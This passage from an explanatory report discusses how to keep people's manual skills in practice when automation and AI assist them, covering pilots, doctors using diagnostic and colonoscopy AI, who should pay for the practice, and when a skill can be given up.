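Hand-flying makes more work for both pilots. In the IATA survey, 82% of respondents said it affected how the crew worked together, and many commented that it left the monitoring pilot with less attention for everything else. This is a good reason to practise on quiet flights in good weather. But a pilot who practises only in calm conditions may struggle in a storm, so the harder exercises belong in a simulator.

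In medicine, working without AI to maintain skill may harm patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. After adjustment, the difference was 12 percentage points, or about one consultation in eight. If the difference is similar in real consultations, a day without AI could harm several patients.

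In colonoscopy, the harm to patients from working without AI is less clear. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, AI mainly helps doctors find very small growths, and nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths from cancer. Doctors using it also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, often without any benefit to the patient. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* reports that the gains in detection are smaller in everyday practice than in trials.

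Even so, practising on patients can be a poor bargain. Take the invented colonoscopy detection rates used earlier: 33% with AI, 28% without it for doctors in practice, and 24% for doctors out of practice. A hospital that does 1,000 of its 10,000 procedures without AI, purely for practice, finds growths in 50 fewer patients. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of procedures, the preserved skill finds growths in only about four more. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than a tenth of procedures before the practice paid for itself. (This leaves out any benefit from practised doctors noticing more of the AI's mistakes while it is on.)

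Doctors could get much of the practice without putting patients at risk by reading old scans or watching recorded colonoscopies with known results, though this takes staff time. With real patients, a doctor could work without seeing the AI's output while a colleague watches it on a separate screen and speaks up if the doctor misses something. Teaching hospitals already accept a similar compromise when a trainee operates under supervision. Having a colleague watch is easier to defend if patients know about it and the colleague can step in before any harm is done.

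### Who should pay?

Workers take their skills with them when they leave, so an employer that pays for practice may not get the full benefit. The standard economic prediction is that employers will therefore provide too little practice. Singh and colleagues find that this need not hold, since skilled people may prefer jobs that keep them in practice. In their model, an employer whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who are the cheapest to improve. If workers can leave, the employer may favour the most skilled instead, which could be a problem if a less skilled worker is on duty when the AI fails.

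Employers also have less reason to preserve skill if other people bear the harm from losing it. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors. It keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. When its checker first fails, it detects 23% of errors instead of 50%. Stronger liability would reduce this difference, but even an organisation that bears all the harm may keep little skill in reserve, as in the case of the excellent checker.

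Insurers could help by inspecting training records, emergency drills and staffing, and charging less to firms that keep their staff in practice. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, argues that the inspections are essential. Without them, insurance weakens a firm's reason to preserve skill, because the insurer pays for part of the damage whether or not the staff are in practice. This result is theoretical, and Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, which could benefit from more auditing.

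The fairest arrangement is for the organisation that relies on people as a safeguard to pay for their practice during working hours, because it gets the savings from automation and decides how much work people still do by hand. A legal minimum amount of practice would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting it.

This doesn't work for people without an employer. In *Hands on*, King advises private owners of jets and turboprops to plan hand-flying into their routine, since most fly far less than airline crews do. That takes self-discipline, but many owners enjoy flying. Drivers who bought an automated car to avoid motorway driving are unlikely to practise it for fun, so a manufacturer that relies on them to take over should probably assume they won't.

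### When a skill can be let go

Some skills are not worth preserving. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good checker, can safely delay the decision or suspend the service, or can bring in qualified help in time. A screening programme can often postpone reading routine scans for a day or two, but an emergency department has to read a bleeding patient's scan immediately.

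Most of the Boeing 747 pilots made mistakes when they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still did in normal flying. An airline could reasonably stop training pilots to navigate by beacons alone if its planes had a second navigation system that could take over from the first, and if it was sure that one fault, such as a loss of satellite signals, could not disable both. Hand-flying is harder to give up, because the autopilot can disconnect for many reasons and most airliners have no other system that can fly the plane.

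A skill may also be useful while the automation is working. Someone who uses an automated insulin system could leave the dosing arithmetic to a separate phone calculator, as long as its settings stay up to date. But they still need to know roughly what a sensible dose is, or a mistyped number could lead to a dangerous injection.

A lost skill can be hard to recover. A hospital can retrain its staff to work on paper while some of them still remember how, but after those people retire it would have to work out the method again. Before an organisation stops training people in a manual skill, it should switch off the main system in an exercise and run on the fallback meant to replace manual work for as long as a real failure might last.
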